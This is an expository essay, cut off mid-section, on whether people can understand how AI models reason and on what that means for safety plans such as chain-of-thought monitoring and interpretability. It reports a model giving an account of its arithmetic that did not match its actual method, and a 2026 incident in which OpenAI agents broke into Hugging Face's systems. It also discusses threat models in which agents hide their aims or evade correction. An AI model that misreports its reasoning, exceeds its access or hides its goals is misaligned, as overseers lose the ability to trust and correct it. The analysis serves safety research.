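# Differences between human and machine reasoning, and plans that depend on human understanding

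## What it means for a machine to reason differently

People and machines can reach the same answer by different routes. The most pressing current case is large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from text and produce text in reply. Many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe assume that people will be able to follow how such systems think. Researchers disagree about whether they will, partly because "thinking differently" can mean several things. A primary-school addition problem can show the difference between some of these meanings.

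*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. Two computations run in parallel. One estimates the total by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a number near 92. The other ignores size and finds that the last digit must be 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which the model outputs.

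The model has memorised the sums of single digits, as most schoolchildren do, but the researchers found no step that carries a 1 from the units to the tens. They then gave the model the same sum in conversation, asked for a one-word answer, and then asked how it had got there. The model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced the one-word answer, they found the same two computations as before.

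The answer was right, and the account correctly described a way to add 36 and 59, but not the method the model had used. Someone who checked only the answer or read only the account would have found nothing wrong.

The tracing is open to question because the researchers study a more legible stand-in that imitates the model imperfectly. They form a hypothesis from the stand-in, then alter the original model to see whether it responds as predicted. For addition, this test is fairly persuasive. The component that handles "6 plus 9" also becomes active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year comes from adding 36 to 1959. When the team replaced that component with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998. However, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they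 present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, without claiming to show how common it is. The addition example establishes that one model from 2024 could reach an answer by one method and describe another, but not how often this happens in the much larger models of 2026.

### Why nobody writes the method

A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula. Text goes in as numbers, layer upon layer of the network multiplies and adds those numbers, and a probability comes out for every word or word-fragment that might come next. The multipliers, which engineers call weights, start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training improves them a little at a time. A program compares the network's prediction with the word that really came next, computes a single number $L$ for the size of the error, and shifts each weight $w$ slightly in the direction that makes the error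 smaller:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of each shift. The program repeats this process passage by passage over an enormous quantity of text. Later rounds of training use other measures of success, such as whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, but they also work by adjusting the weights slightly.

Engineers choose the shape of the formula, the training text and the measure of error, but not how the network will add numbers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed" and describes it as mostly the product of repeating one simple step with a hard-to-imagine amount of computing. Lindsey and colleagues compare the result to a living organism, because evolution also produces intricate mechanisms from simple principles.

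This also suggests why the model misdescribed its own arithmetic. When it has to produce "95", the error measure is equally low for any weights that yield 95, whether they carry the 1 or combine a rough estimate with a last digit. When it has to produce an explanation, the error measure is lower for text that resembles what people write about addition, which is that they carry the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, gives this as a possible reason, and it seems a good one, because the model learned to do sums and to talk about them from different evidence. People aren't necessarily much better off, since even neuroscientists, as the same piece points out, don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

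Three terms help describe what a network learns in training. A *concept* is a distinction, such as poisonous versus edible or prime versus composite, that a mind or model uses to sort, predict or act on things. A *representation* is the pattern of internal activity a model uses to encode something. An *ontology* is the whole set of concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world.

A medical example illustrates the first two. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the notes on a woman thirty weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked it to choose one other symptom to ask about. The notes pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, without using the word. Patterns of activity that normally accompany the word still appeared in the model, and it proposed asking about disturbed vision, a warning sign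 of the condition. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model's top choice changed to loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. The model had a concept of preeclampsia, in the sense that it used the distinction, and the researchers had found at least part of that concept's representation.

Representations are hard to find because they are rarely confined to a single neuron (one of the network's simple computing units). Researchers think models hold more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron serves several unrelated purposes. This is why the team needed its stand-in, which spreads the activity over 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing. A person then reads the texts that activate a feature and names it.

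Not every pattern in a network's activity represents a distinction. If $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_m)$ lists the activity levels at some point in the network, anyone can draw a boundary through the space of possible values of $z$ and declare that it separates two kinds of state, but most such boundaries play no part in how the model works. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) therefore sets two conditions. An internal structure represents a distinction if its variation systematically tracks some regularity across a range of contexts and if it plays a reproducible part in the model's computation or output. The preeclampsia pattern plausibly meets both conditions.

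Ontologies differ among people as well. Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy*, a lighter blue, and *siniy*, a darker one, where English speakers can just say "blue". English speakers can still see the difference and quickly learn the words. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that having a word is separate from having a representation, so a missing word is weak evidence of a missing concept.

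### Three kinds of divergence

*Divergence* is a convenient name for any difference between human and machine reasoning, as long as the writer says what differs. The difference may be in the method, the length or the concepts.

The addition case is a difference in method, and an unfamiliar method can be quite easy to learn. Specialists needed new instruments to discover this one, but a paragraph was enough to explain it. To add 47 and 28, for example, a reader can estimate that roughly 50 plus roughly 30 is a little under 80, notice that 7 plus 8 ends in 5, and conclude that the sum is 75. The procedure looks odd because nobody teaches it, but each of its parts (near, ends in, plus) is already familiar to the reader.

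Reasoning can also be too long to read, even for someone who knows every idea in it. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pierucci and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' raw reasoning, many of them extremely long. The amount of material made it harder to work out what had happened.

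Length also makes a network's internal computation hard to understand. In March 2025 Anthropic said that a person needed a few hours to understand its traces of that computation, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Newer models were already writing out reasoning that ran to thousands of words.

The remaining possibility is reasoning built on concepts that no person has. A concept doesn't qualify just because it is new. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of a mermaid, which nobody has met but anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand. As a hypothetical case that would qualify, they imagine a single internal feature that becomes active for a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in music (where the harmony prepares an ending and then goes elsewhere), an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that alters the result of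 a computer program. A human observer would say that all of these upset an expectation. They suppose that the model groups them by a more exact relation, which "upset expectation" only roughly approximates, and uses that relation to decide what to do next.

Pierucci and colleagues move between two claims about concepts that no person has. In some places they describe distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists, and in others they describe concepts that humans are "themselves incapable of representing". Nobody had the concept of entropy in 1800, but physics students now learn it in a term. People might likewise be able to learn a concept they lack today, or it might stay out of reach however well someone taught it. A feature that nobody can name could reflect either kind of concept.

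These kinds of difference can occur together, since a ten-thousand-page transcript may also contain strange methods. They still need separate treatment because what helps with one may not help with another. For example, a summary can shorten a long argument but cannot supply a concept the reader lacks.

### Alien minds and strange intelligence

Writers on AI often use the word "alien", but not always with the same meaning. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish four uses.

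Some writers who say that machines reason differently mean that they have different *capabilities*. Pachocki, for example, argues in his essay that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that a system can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. He also warns that a mind produced by such a different process can't be assumed to hold human values or to generalise from them as a person would. Capabilities beyond ours may still be ones we recognise. A pocket calculator does long division faster than any person can, but people still understand long division.

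Others mean that a machine has different *goals*. Marks, Lindsey and Olah have proposed that training selects one human-like character, the assistant, out of many that a language model can play. They also consider a rival hypothesis, that a different kind of agent lies beneath the character and merely acts the part, and that its psychology might be "alien or inscrutable". Yet goals that diverge from human intentions can often be stated in plain words, such as "acquire as much computing power as possible".

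Artiles and colleagues use the term "alien ideas" for research directions that are scientifically coherent but that existing research communities would be unlikely to think of. Once someone has written such an idea down, scientists can test and debate it like any other.

Pierucci and colleagues mean a stronger case, alien *representations*, which are distinctions that a model encodes and uses but that human concepts cannot adequately express. Of the four kinds of alienness, only this one requires the system's concepts to differ from human ones. A system could be far more capable than any person, pursue terrible goals and produce discoveries no one would have made, while using only concepts that people share. Evidence for one kind of alienness is therefore not evidence for the others, although popular discussion often treats it that way.

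In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it thinks like us, and *strange* if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses doesn't match what we are used to. A strange intelligence is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and even within a single domain it may combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. They argue against ranking minds on one scale, with narrow programs at the bottom, humans in the middle and superintelligence at the top. If intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, there are a great many goals and environments to consider, and they see no way of weighting them into a single score that isn't arbitrary.

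Chilson and Schwitzgebel take one example from image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person sees a change, yet a program that had labelled it correctly will now label it as something absurd. Critics have taken this as proof that the program never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the reading of Ilyas and colleagues, whose experiments indicated that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people do not see. On this view, the absurd label reflects a blind spot, comparable to a person's susceptibility to optical illusions. The argument shows only that a bizarre mistake is compatible with high ability, and a critic could reply that it is compatible with low ability too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this limit when they warn against drawing general conclusions from any single test, whether the system passes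 or fails.

Their most useful distinction here is between outward familiarity, which means that an intelligence acts like us, and inward familiarity, which means that it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition was outwardly familiar in both its answer and its schoolbook explanation, but only partly familiar inwardly. Strangeness in their sense doesn't settle whether a system's concepts are human. A system might have wildly uneven abilities but only human concepts, or match a typical person on every task while using categories no person has thought of.

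### Where safety plans lean on understanding

Plans for making advanced AI safe depend on people understanding a model's account of its reasoning, its actual method or its answer, the three things separated in the example of 36 + 59. In some plans, overseers look for signs of trouble in a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes for itself before it answers. Pachocki calls this OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave outside training. In others, researchers in *interpretability*, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, search its representations for concepts they recognise, such as deception. Other plans rely on people, perhaps with the help of weaker AI systems, to judge whether a proof, a program or a plan is good even though they could not have produced it themselves.

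## The view that capable minds arrive at the same concepts

All of these plans become easier if capable machines sort the world into roughly the same categories as people do. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has made the best-developed case for expecting this. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured.

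In *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) explain the idea with a mouse running from a cat. Noise soon swamps the movements of the cat's individual hairs, so they never affect the mouse in any way it could predict, but the cat's position and direction do. A dog or a robot that had to avoid the cat would need to track the same two things, even if it had little else in common with the mouse. No mind can store everything, so each must discard most details, and in Wentworth's view the world largely determines which ones are worth keeping.

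The hypothesis combines three claims, any of which could be false on its own. The first is that a short summary of a system captures nearly everything about it that matters far away. The second is that ordinary human concepts are summaries of this kind. The third is that a wide range of minds will find and use these summaries. For example, machines might all find the same summaries, but the human concept of justice might not be among them.

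Children's word learning gives the hypothesis some support. A child can learn "dog" from a handful of examples, although countless categories would fit those examples equally well. The child must have narrowed these to a few likely categories before hearing the word, and other people must have narrowed them to much the same few. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that this is weak evidence about minds in general, since all these people have human brains.

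The hypothesis, if true, makes *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) easier. People care about their children, their friends and perhaps forests, and hardly ever about particular arrangements of atoms. Giving a machine a goal that concerns human welfare, or checking whether it is planning a deception, requires finding the matching concept inside the machine. Under the hypothesis, the concept is probably there already, a few examples should be enough to identify it, and a method that finds it in one model has a good chance of working on the next. But a machine could have an excellent concept of human welfare and still be indifferent to it.

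### When one mind can recover another's concept

Philosophers have long known that two models can make exactly the same predictions while having completely different internal structures, a difficulty W. V. O. Quine made famous. Agreement in predictions therefore doesn't seem to guarantee any agreement in concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that it does guarantee this for one class of concepts.

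They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model explains the observations with a *latent variable*, a quantity the reasoner infers but does not observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is *natural* over $X_1$ and $X_2$ if it meets two conditions.

The first is *mediation*. Once $\Lambda$ is known, neither observation carries any further information about the other:

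$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The other is *redundancy*. Each observation is enough by itself to determine $\Lambda$, so there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ for which

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Temperature nearly meets both conditions. When the gas in a sealed container has reached equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated portions gives the temperature (redundancy). Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion reveal almost nothing more about those in the other (mediation). Mediation requires $\Lambda$ to contain everything that the observations share, and redundancy prevents it from containing anything else.

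The main theorem concerns any variable $R$ that satisfies redundancy and any variable $M$ that satisfies mediation. It states that $R$ must be a function of $M$. When $R$ has a countable set of possible values, the exact case takes only a few lines to prove. Fix a value $m$ of $M$. Given that value, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both are equal to $R$. For any value $r$, therefore,

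$$\begin{aligned} P(R=r \mid m) &= P(f_1(X_1)=r,\; f_2(X_2)=r \mid m)\\ &= P(f_1(X_1)=r \mid m)\; P(f_2(X_2)=r \mid m)\\ &= P(R=r \mid m)^2 \end{aligned}$$

The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1, so $R$ has one value with certainty given $m$. In other words, $R$ is a function of $M$.

Suppose that Alice's concept is natural and Bob's is any latent variable that explains the connection between the two observations. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every pair of observations, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ also coincide in Bob's model. We can therefore take Alice's concept as $R$ and Bob's as $M$, so Alice's concept is a function of Bob's. She can be sure of this without knowing anything else about how Bob thinks.

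Wentworth and Lorell also show that only natural latents give Alice this assurance. Bob can use all of $X_1$ as his latent variable, because once $X_1$ is known there is nothing more to learn about it. Alice's concept must then be a function of $X_1$ to be recoverable from Bob's. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her concept must be a function of $X_2$ too. Being a function of each is the redundancy condition. If Bob's concept is also natural, each concept is a function of the other, and they differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

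### Two batches of coin flips

Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorem would be of little use if it failed whenever its conditions were slightly off. Wentworth and Lorell test this with a biased coin. Let $p$ be the coin's chance of landing heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. The two observations are the first 1,000 flips and the next 1,000.

Mediation holds exactly, because anyone who knows $p$ learns nothing about the second batch from seeing the first. Redundancy holds only approximately. The share of heads in a batch estimates $p$ with a standard error of

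$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{1000}} \le 0.016$$

so one batch might suggest a bias of 0.61 and the other 0.60. Each fixes the bias closely but not perfectly.

Wentworth and Lorell measure the imperfection with a coarser concept, the median of the first batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch nearly always has the same median. They find that someone who has seen only the second batch is left with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

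In the approximate case, Alice's concept is no longer strictly a function of Bob's, but knowing Bob's leaves only a little doubt about hers. If $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the error in mediation and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ the error in redundancy, then

$$H(R \mid M) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where $H(R \mid M)$ is the average doubt about $R$ that remains once $M$ is known. For the coin, the error in mediation is zero, so a mind that thinks in terms of the bias can recover the median to within about 0.12 bits. For a yes-or-no question, that is as much doubt as remains when one answer is about 98 per cent likely. The bound is cautious here, since a direct calculation gives roughly 0.04 bits.

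However, the guarantee holds only on average, and the doubt varies from case to case. A coin with a bias of 0.7 leaves almost no doubt, while a perfectly fair coin leaves about one bit, which means that knowing the bias doesn't help at all. Similarly, a translation between two minds could be excellent on average but worthless in a small group of cases. That would matter a good deal if the concept were "harmful" and the small group contained the cases an overseer most needed to catch.

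The size of the error also depends on how the reasoners divide up their evidence. One roll of a die reveals almost nothing about whether the die is loaded, but 500 rolls reveal a lot. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones before applying the theorem.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that both minds make the same predictions about the same observations, but the machines that worry people most are those that predict better than people do. Wentworth and Lorell can reply that the two minds need only agree about the two observations in question. A machine might understand proteins far better than any biologist and still agree with everyone else about where a thrown ball will land. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) gives the readings of scientific instruments as an example of something different agents might agree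 on. The reply seems fair for familiar concepts, but it doesn't assure us about the concepts a machine uses in areas where it predicts better than we do, which are the most likely place to find concepts that no person has.

Even where the assumption holds, the theorem shows only that a concept can be recovered from the other mind's ontology, not that the other mind uses it. If Bob explains the coin by memorising the entire first batch, Alice can work out from his record which side came up more often, but Bob may never have done so himself. In that case, he wouldn't have a representation of it under Pierucci and colleagues' two conditions, because it would play no part in his reasoning. The theorem also doesn't limit how difficult the recovery may be. The prime factors of a 600-digit number are a function of that number, but nobody knows a practical way to compute them when the number is well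 chosen.

Wentworth and Lorell think that minds will tend to use natural latents, but they argue for this informally. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything two observations share, so a system that must pass information through a bottleneck benefits from passing on just that variable. It is also the largest variable that each observation determines by itself, so a system that must work with missing or unreliable inputs benefits from keeping track of it. Both pressures plausibly act on neural networks, though nobody has proved that they are strong enough to make the networks use natural latents.

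A related theory by Sam Eisenstat is meant to explain more about how minds organise many concepts at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) illustrates it with an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. A visitor may ask several questions, and the clerk must fetch every notebook labelled with any of them. The aim is to keep the pile small. If questions about fluids and questions about animal populations both require differential equations, that material should have its own notebook, so that the clerk doesn't fetch it twice for a visitor who asks about both. In the ideal arrangement, the clerk never carries more information than the answers require. Eisenstat proved that any two arrangements close to this ideal must contain approximately corresponding concepts.

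*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that Wentworth and Lorell's result on two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. It is mildly encouraging that two separate starting points lead to the same kind of agreement. But the ideal arrangement isn't always possible, even approximately, and the theory counts only the effort of fetching information, not the computing the clerks do. Real minds have limited computing power, and a machine with far more of it than a person might find it worthwhile to organise its knowledge quite differently.

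### Whether human concepts are natural

A more basic objection is that people disagree about concepts despite having nearly identical brains. In the discussion of Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter describes traditional Pacific navigators, who imagine a third island off to the side of their route and track its position against the stars as they travel. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. The navigators, in turn, had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. If two groups of people can misunderstand each other this badly, it seems optimistic to expect humans and neural networks to share an ontology.

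Wentworth replies that he never claimed every mind uses every natural abstraction. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are separate from one another, with nothing natural in between. Two people who both have a concept of snow will therefore have the same one, and a few examples will establish which concept they mean.

This answers the objection about the navigators, since the anthropologists did eventually work out what the navigators were doing. But some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and another commenter suggests that we may likewise lack natural abstractions that a machine will find first. So even if the hypothesis is true, machines could reason with concepts that no person has yet, though there would be some reason to hope that people could learn them.

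Moral concepts raise a harder problem. A tree is much the same to any observer, so the concept of a tree may depend mainly on trees. The concept of justice probably also depends on human social instincts, which are complicated and reflect the accidents of our evolution. A mind without those instincts might have no reason to form it. The commenter who raises this problem on Wentworth's post suggests a partial answer, which Wentworth accepts, that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it. A machine that needs to predict people has to track what they care about, even if it would never have used those categories for its own purposes. This works as long as people make a large difference to what happens. Wentworth doesn't treat the natural abstraction hypothesis as settled, since he has described a way it could fail.

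### Why trained networks might converge

A separate argument starts from how engineers train neural networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that different networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either are supposed to be recovering the world that casts them. The paper's arguments don't depend on the models available in 2024.

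Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

- **More tasks.** Many different representations are good enough for one task, but far fewer are good enough for a thousand. As networks learn to do more, their options shrink.
- **More capacity.** If there is a best representation, two small networks may both be too limited to reach it and settle for different substitutes. Larger networks are more likely to reach it, and so to end up in the same place.
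- **A bias towards simplicity.** A huge network could fit its data in some needlessly complicated way of its own. In practice training tends to favour simple solutions, and there are fewer of those to choose from.

They also work out an idealised case. Imagine a world made of separate events, each of which produces exactly one picture and one sentence, so that either is enough to identify the event. One network sees only pictures. In training it receives pairs of pictures and learns to tell whether they come from events close together in time or from events picked at random. It gives each picture $x$ a list of numbers $f(x)$, and it scores a pair by multiplying the two lists together entry by entry and adding up the results. Under mild conditions, the best possible scores are

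$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two pictures occur close together and $c$ is a constant. The fraction compares how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance. A second network does the same with sentences. Because pictures and sentences both match events one to one, two sentences go together exactly as often as the corresponding pictures do. The two networks therefore arrive at the same table of similarities, apart from the constant, although neither has seen the other's data.

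Colour is a small real example. Other researchers had found that language models, which learn only from text, place colours at distances from one another that resemble the distances people perceive. Huh and colleagues reproduced this, then recovered roughly the same layout from how often colours appear together in photographs.

The paper acknowledges that real observations don't match events one to one. No photograph expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks will then converge only as far as their sources share information. They limit the argument to systems that perform many tasks, since a narrow system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with how the world is. The similarity they measured between language models and vision models was far from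 complete.

The most serious objection is that the networks could resemble one another for reasons unrelated to reality. They learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write, and their designs are similar too. Huh and colleagues themselves say that researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit the available hardware. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) offers evidence that design matters, reporting a similarity between language models of 0.864 before any training and 0.612 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

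A defender can answer that shared designs don't explain why networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text should grow more alike as they improve. More importantly, anyone who wants to oversee a machine needs it to share *human* concepts, whether or not those concepts also best fit the structure of the world. If networks resemble each other because they all learn from people, that helps the overseer. One of the commenters on Wentworth's post similarly argues that training a system to predict the English captions of pictures encourages it to represent the pictures in terms of English concepts. But this benefit should weaken as machines learn more from simulations, instruments and their own trial and error, and less from what people have written.

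*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity between networks also doesn't establish what their representations are about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A frog snaps at both flies and small dark pellets, so a record of when it snaps can't establish whether it has a concept of flies or of small dark moving things. Similarly, a pattern in a network that matches "honest answer" in every test might instead track "answer that looks honest to the people who set the tests". If two networks both contain the pattern, they may simply share the same unwanted concept. To find out which concept it is, overseers need cases where the two concepts apply differently, and they can only construct such cases if they have thought of the alternative.

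### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that people can, in principle, understand any explanation that any mind can. This view is also optimistic, but he doesn't argue that machines will arrive at our concepts by themselves. If he is right, a machine might have concepts that nobody has today, but people could in principle learn them if taught well enough.

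The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers him in two steps in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch* episode. The first is that brains, like ordinary computers, are universal, which means they can run any program if they have enough time and memory. Any advantage another mind gets from its hardware must therefore come down to speed and memory, and people can add to both with computers or even pencil and paper.

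Deutsch also rejects the idea that certain concepts would remain closed to us however much hardware we added. He regards this as a claim that the world can't be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he calls this claim "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

Critics reply that running a program isn't the same as understanding it. A kindergarten child can learn to manipulate the symbols of logic by following rules, so in a sense the child can carry out any computation, but has no idea what the steps are for. A person who spent a lifetime running a superhuman mind's program by hand might understand as little. If understanding takes more than computing, the universality of computers doesn't show that human understanding is universal. It also isn't clear that a concept beyond human reach would have to be supernatural,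 since it could be part of a good explanation that some other mind grasps.

Deutsch's defenders say this misreads him, because he treats computing and explaining as separate kinds of universality. He would say that the child lacks knowledge, which is software and can be acquired. That is a reasonable answer about the child, who will grow up and may study logic, but the general claim that people can acquire the knowledge to understand any explanation remains a conjecture. We know of no explanation that people can't understand, but it isn't obvious how we would notice one if it existed.

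The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, raises a more practical doubt, about whether the speed and memory of human brains can be expanded so easily. Deutsch accepts that both are limited at any given time, so even on his account a piece of reasoning can be too long for a person to follow. One of his examples also shows that a person who could learn something in principle may never do so. His colleague Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin, and nothing about Hall's brain prevents it, but Deutsch says Hall never will, because he won't want it enough to go through the process of learning it. Similarly, an overseer might be able to understand a machine's concepts after ten years of study but have to make a decision the same day.

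## The view that machines will use concepts people lack

Unlike Wentworth, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects machines to use concepts that people lack. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists his reasons. In point 33 he writes that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He thinks what goes on inside it would very likely not translate into comprehensible human thinking, even if people could see past the numbers it is made of.

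Yudkowsky gives no argument for this in point 33, but he gives one in point 32. People's words show only the surface of their thinking, and the processes underneath leave no record that engineers could put in a training set. A network that learns to predict human writing therefore can't copy the thinking that produced it and has to develop its own methods. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition fits this argument well, since its training data included plenty of text about carrying the 1, yet it worked out sums differently. But the parts of its method were familiar ones. Yudkowsky's argument makes it likely that a network's methods will differ from people's, but leaves open whether its concepts will too.

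Yudkowsky introduced the original version of *AGI Ruin* as a poorly organised list of rants, and he later took a milder position in the discussion below Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He says there that a machine's concepts may well resemble ours where they serve only to predict the natural world, and that he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons. He expects less resemblance in concepts about what one can do with things, and the least in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. "Easy to understand" is one of these. A machine that experiences nothing like effort might sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them, with no general category for the easy ones.

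He thinks that human values and *corrigibility* (a machine's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) are both heavily reflective. If he is right, the differences will be greatest in the concepts that safety plans most depend on.

A machine that needs to predict people would still have reason to track what they value, as with the concept of justice. One reader compared this to forecasting the mistakes students will make on a problem, which is easier if you know the right answer. Similarly, a machine can better predict what people say about their values if it has worked out what they are trying to describe. This is a good reason to expect some concept of human values in a machine that learns mostly from people, but it has no bearing on whether the machine also has concepts of its own workings that nobody shares.

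### What would follow if translation failed

Wentworth thinks this disagreement accounts for most of the difference between his outlook and Yudkowsky's. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about it at 10 to 20 per cent, and says that if so, a 99 per cent probability of doom would be reasonable.

To show why, Wentworth describes a deliberately extreme case in which people build agents far more powerful than themselves, and human concepts can't be stated faithfully in the agents' ontology, perhaps because the statement would be too long to fit inside the machine. The agents then can't faithfully represent an order to protect humans. They may instead care about a category of their own that has matched "human" so far, and later replace people with something that takes fewer resources but still falls within the category. Instructions fail for the same reason, and so does corrigibility,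 unless it turns out to be simple enough to state in any ontology. Interpretability tools, however good, would find only rough correlations that break down in new situations. Wentworth adds that the agents would know all this and would have reason to hide their long-term aims.

He takes more seriously the view that a translation exists but is very long, so instilling the concept requires great precision. Suppose that every part of a definition has to be right and that each part independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. A definition with ten parts is then correct 99 per cent of the time, and one with 10,000 parts about once in 22,000 attempts.

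David Jilk, replying to Wentworth, objects that a machine that couldn't make sense of human concepts would be handicapped too, because it couldn't learn from human textbooks or equations. It would have to rebuild science through its own experiments, which take time however fast it computes, and it would be bad at manipulating people. If it understands us well enough to use our science, it can probably understand our values too. This seems a strong reply to the extreme case, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's milder position that a machine could share our physics and still lack our reflective concepts.

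### A predictor that works in quantum fields

Wentworth imagines a machine that deals with people successfully without using human concepts. It models the entire world in terms of quantum field theory, which describes matter at the smallest scales as disturbances in fields that fill all of space. It can predict what a person will say next, because the person is part of what it simulates, but no step of the calculation uses the category "person" or "promise". To give it an instruction in its own terms, someone would have to specify the instruction field by field.

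A reader objected that the machine would need our concepts to answer a physics exam. Wentworth replied that it could simulate what happens after each sound it could play through its speaker, then play whichever one leads to the target result. It could pass the exam by modeling the examiner as a physical object, without interpreting the questions.

The reader then asked why this would matter if the machine can always work out what people would accept. Another participant answered that the problem arises when no overseer is present. During training, an overseer's approval coincides with physical events, such as the vibration of the air when she says yes, so a machine that predicts those events gets everything right. Once the machine acts alone, there is no actual approval to predict, and it relies on whatever proxy it learned, which could be almost anything if it represents the world in terms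 of quantum fields.

Another person said that this sounds like the ordinary worry that a system might fail to generalise. That is partly right, since a machine with entirely human concepts could also confuse "honest" with "looks honest". But people can test for a mistake they have thought of, and they have no list of the mistakes a machine might make when reasoning in terms of fields.

No real system could work this way. In general, a complete quantum description of 300 particles with two possible states each takes $2^{300}$ numbers, or about $10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wentworth was playing devil's advocate, and had explained in *Alignment By Default* (2020) why he expects real systems to differ. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest contains everything there is to know about trees, but nothing in it picks them out. It can work without the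 concept of a tree only because it passes around enormous amounts of information. Networks with limited capacity have to summarise, and researchers had already found networks in which a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, responds to trees. He gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a similarly simple encoding of human values.

So the predictor proves only that successful prediction doesn't logically require human concepts. The more realistic worry is that a machine will summarise the world, as we do, but find better summaries than ours.

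### Past the human level

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described this possibility in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah is a pioneer of interpretability who led a research team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger warns that the account is his own interpretation of Olah's views. He presents it as a curve that plots how easy a model is to interpret against how powerful it is.

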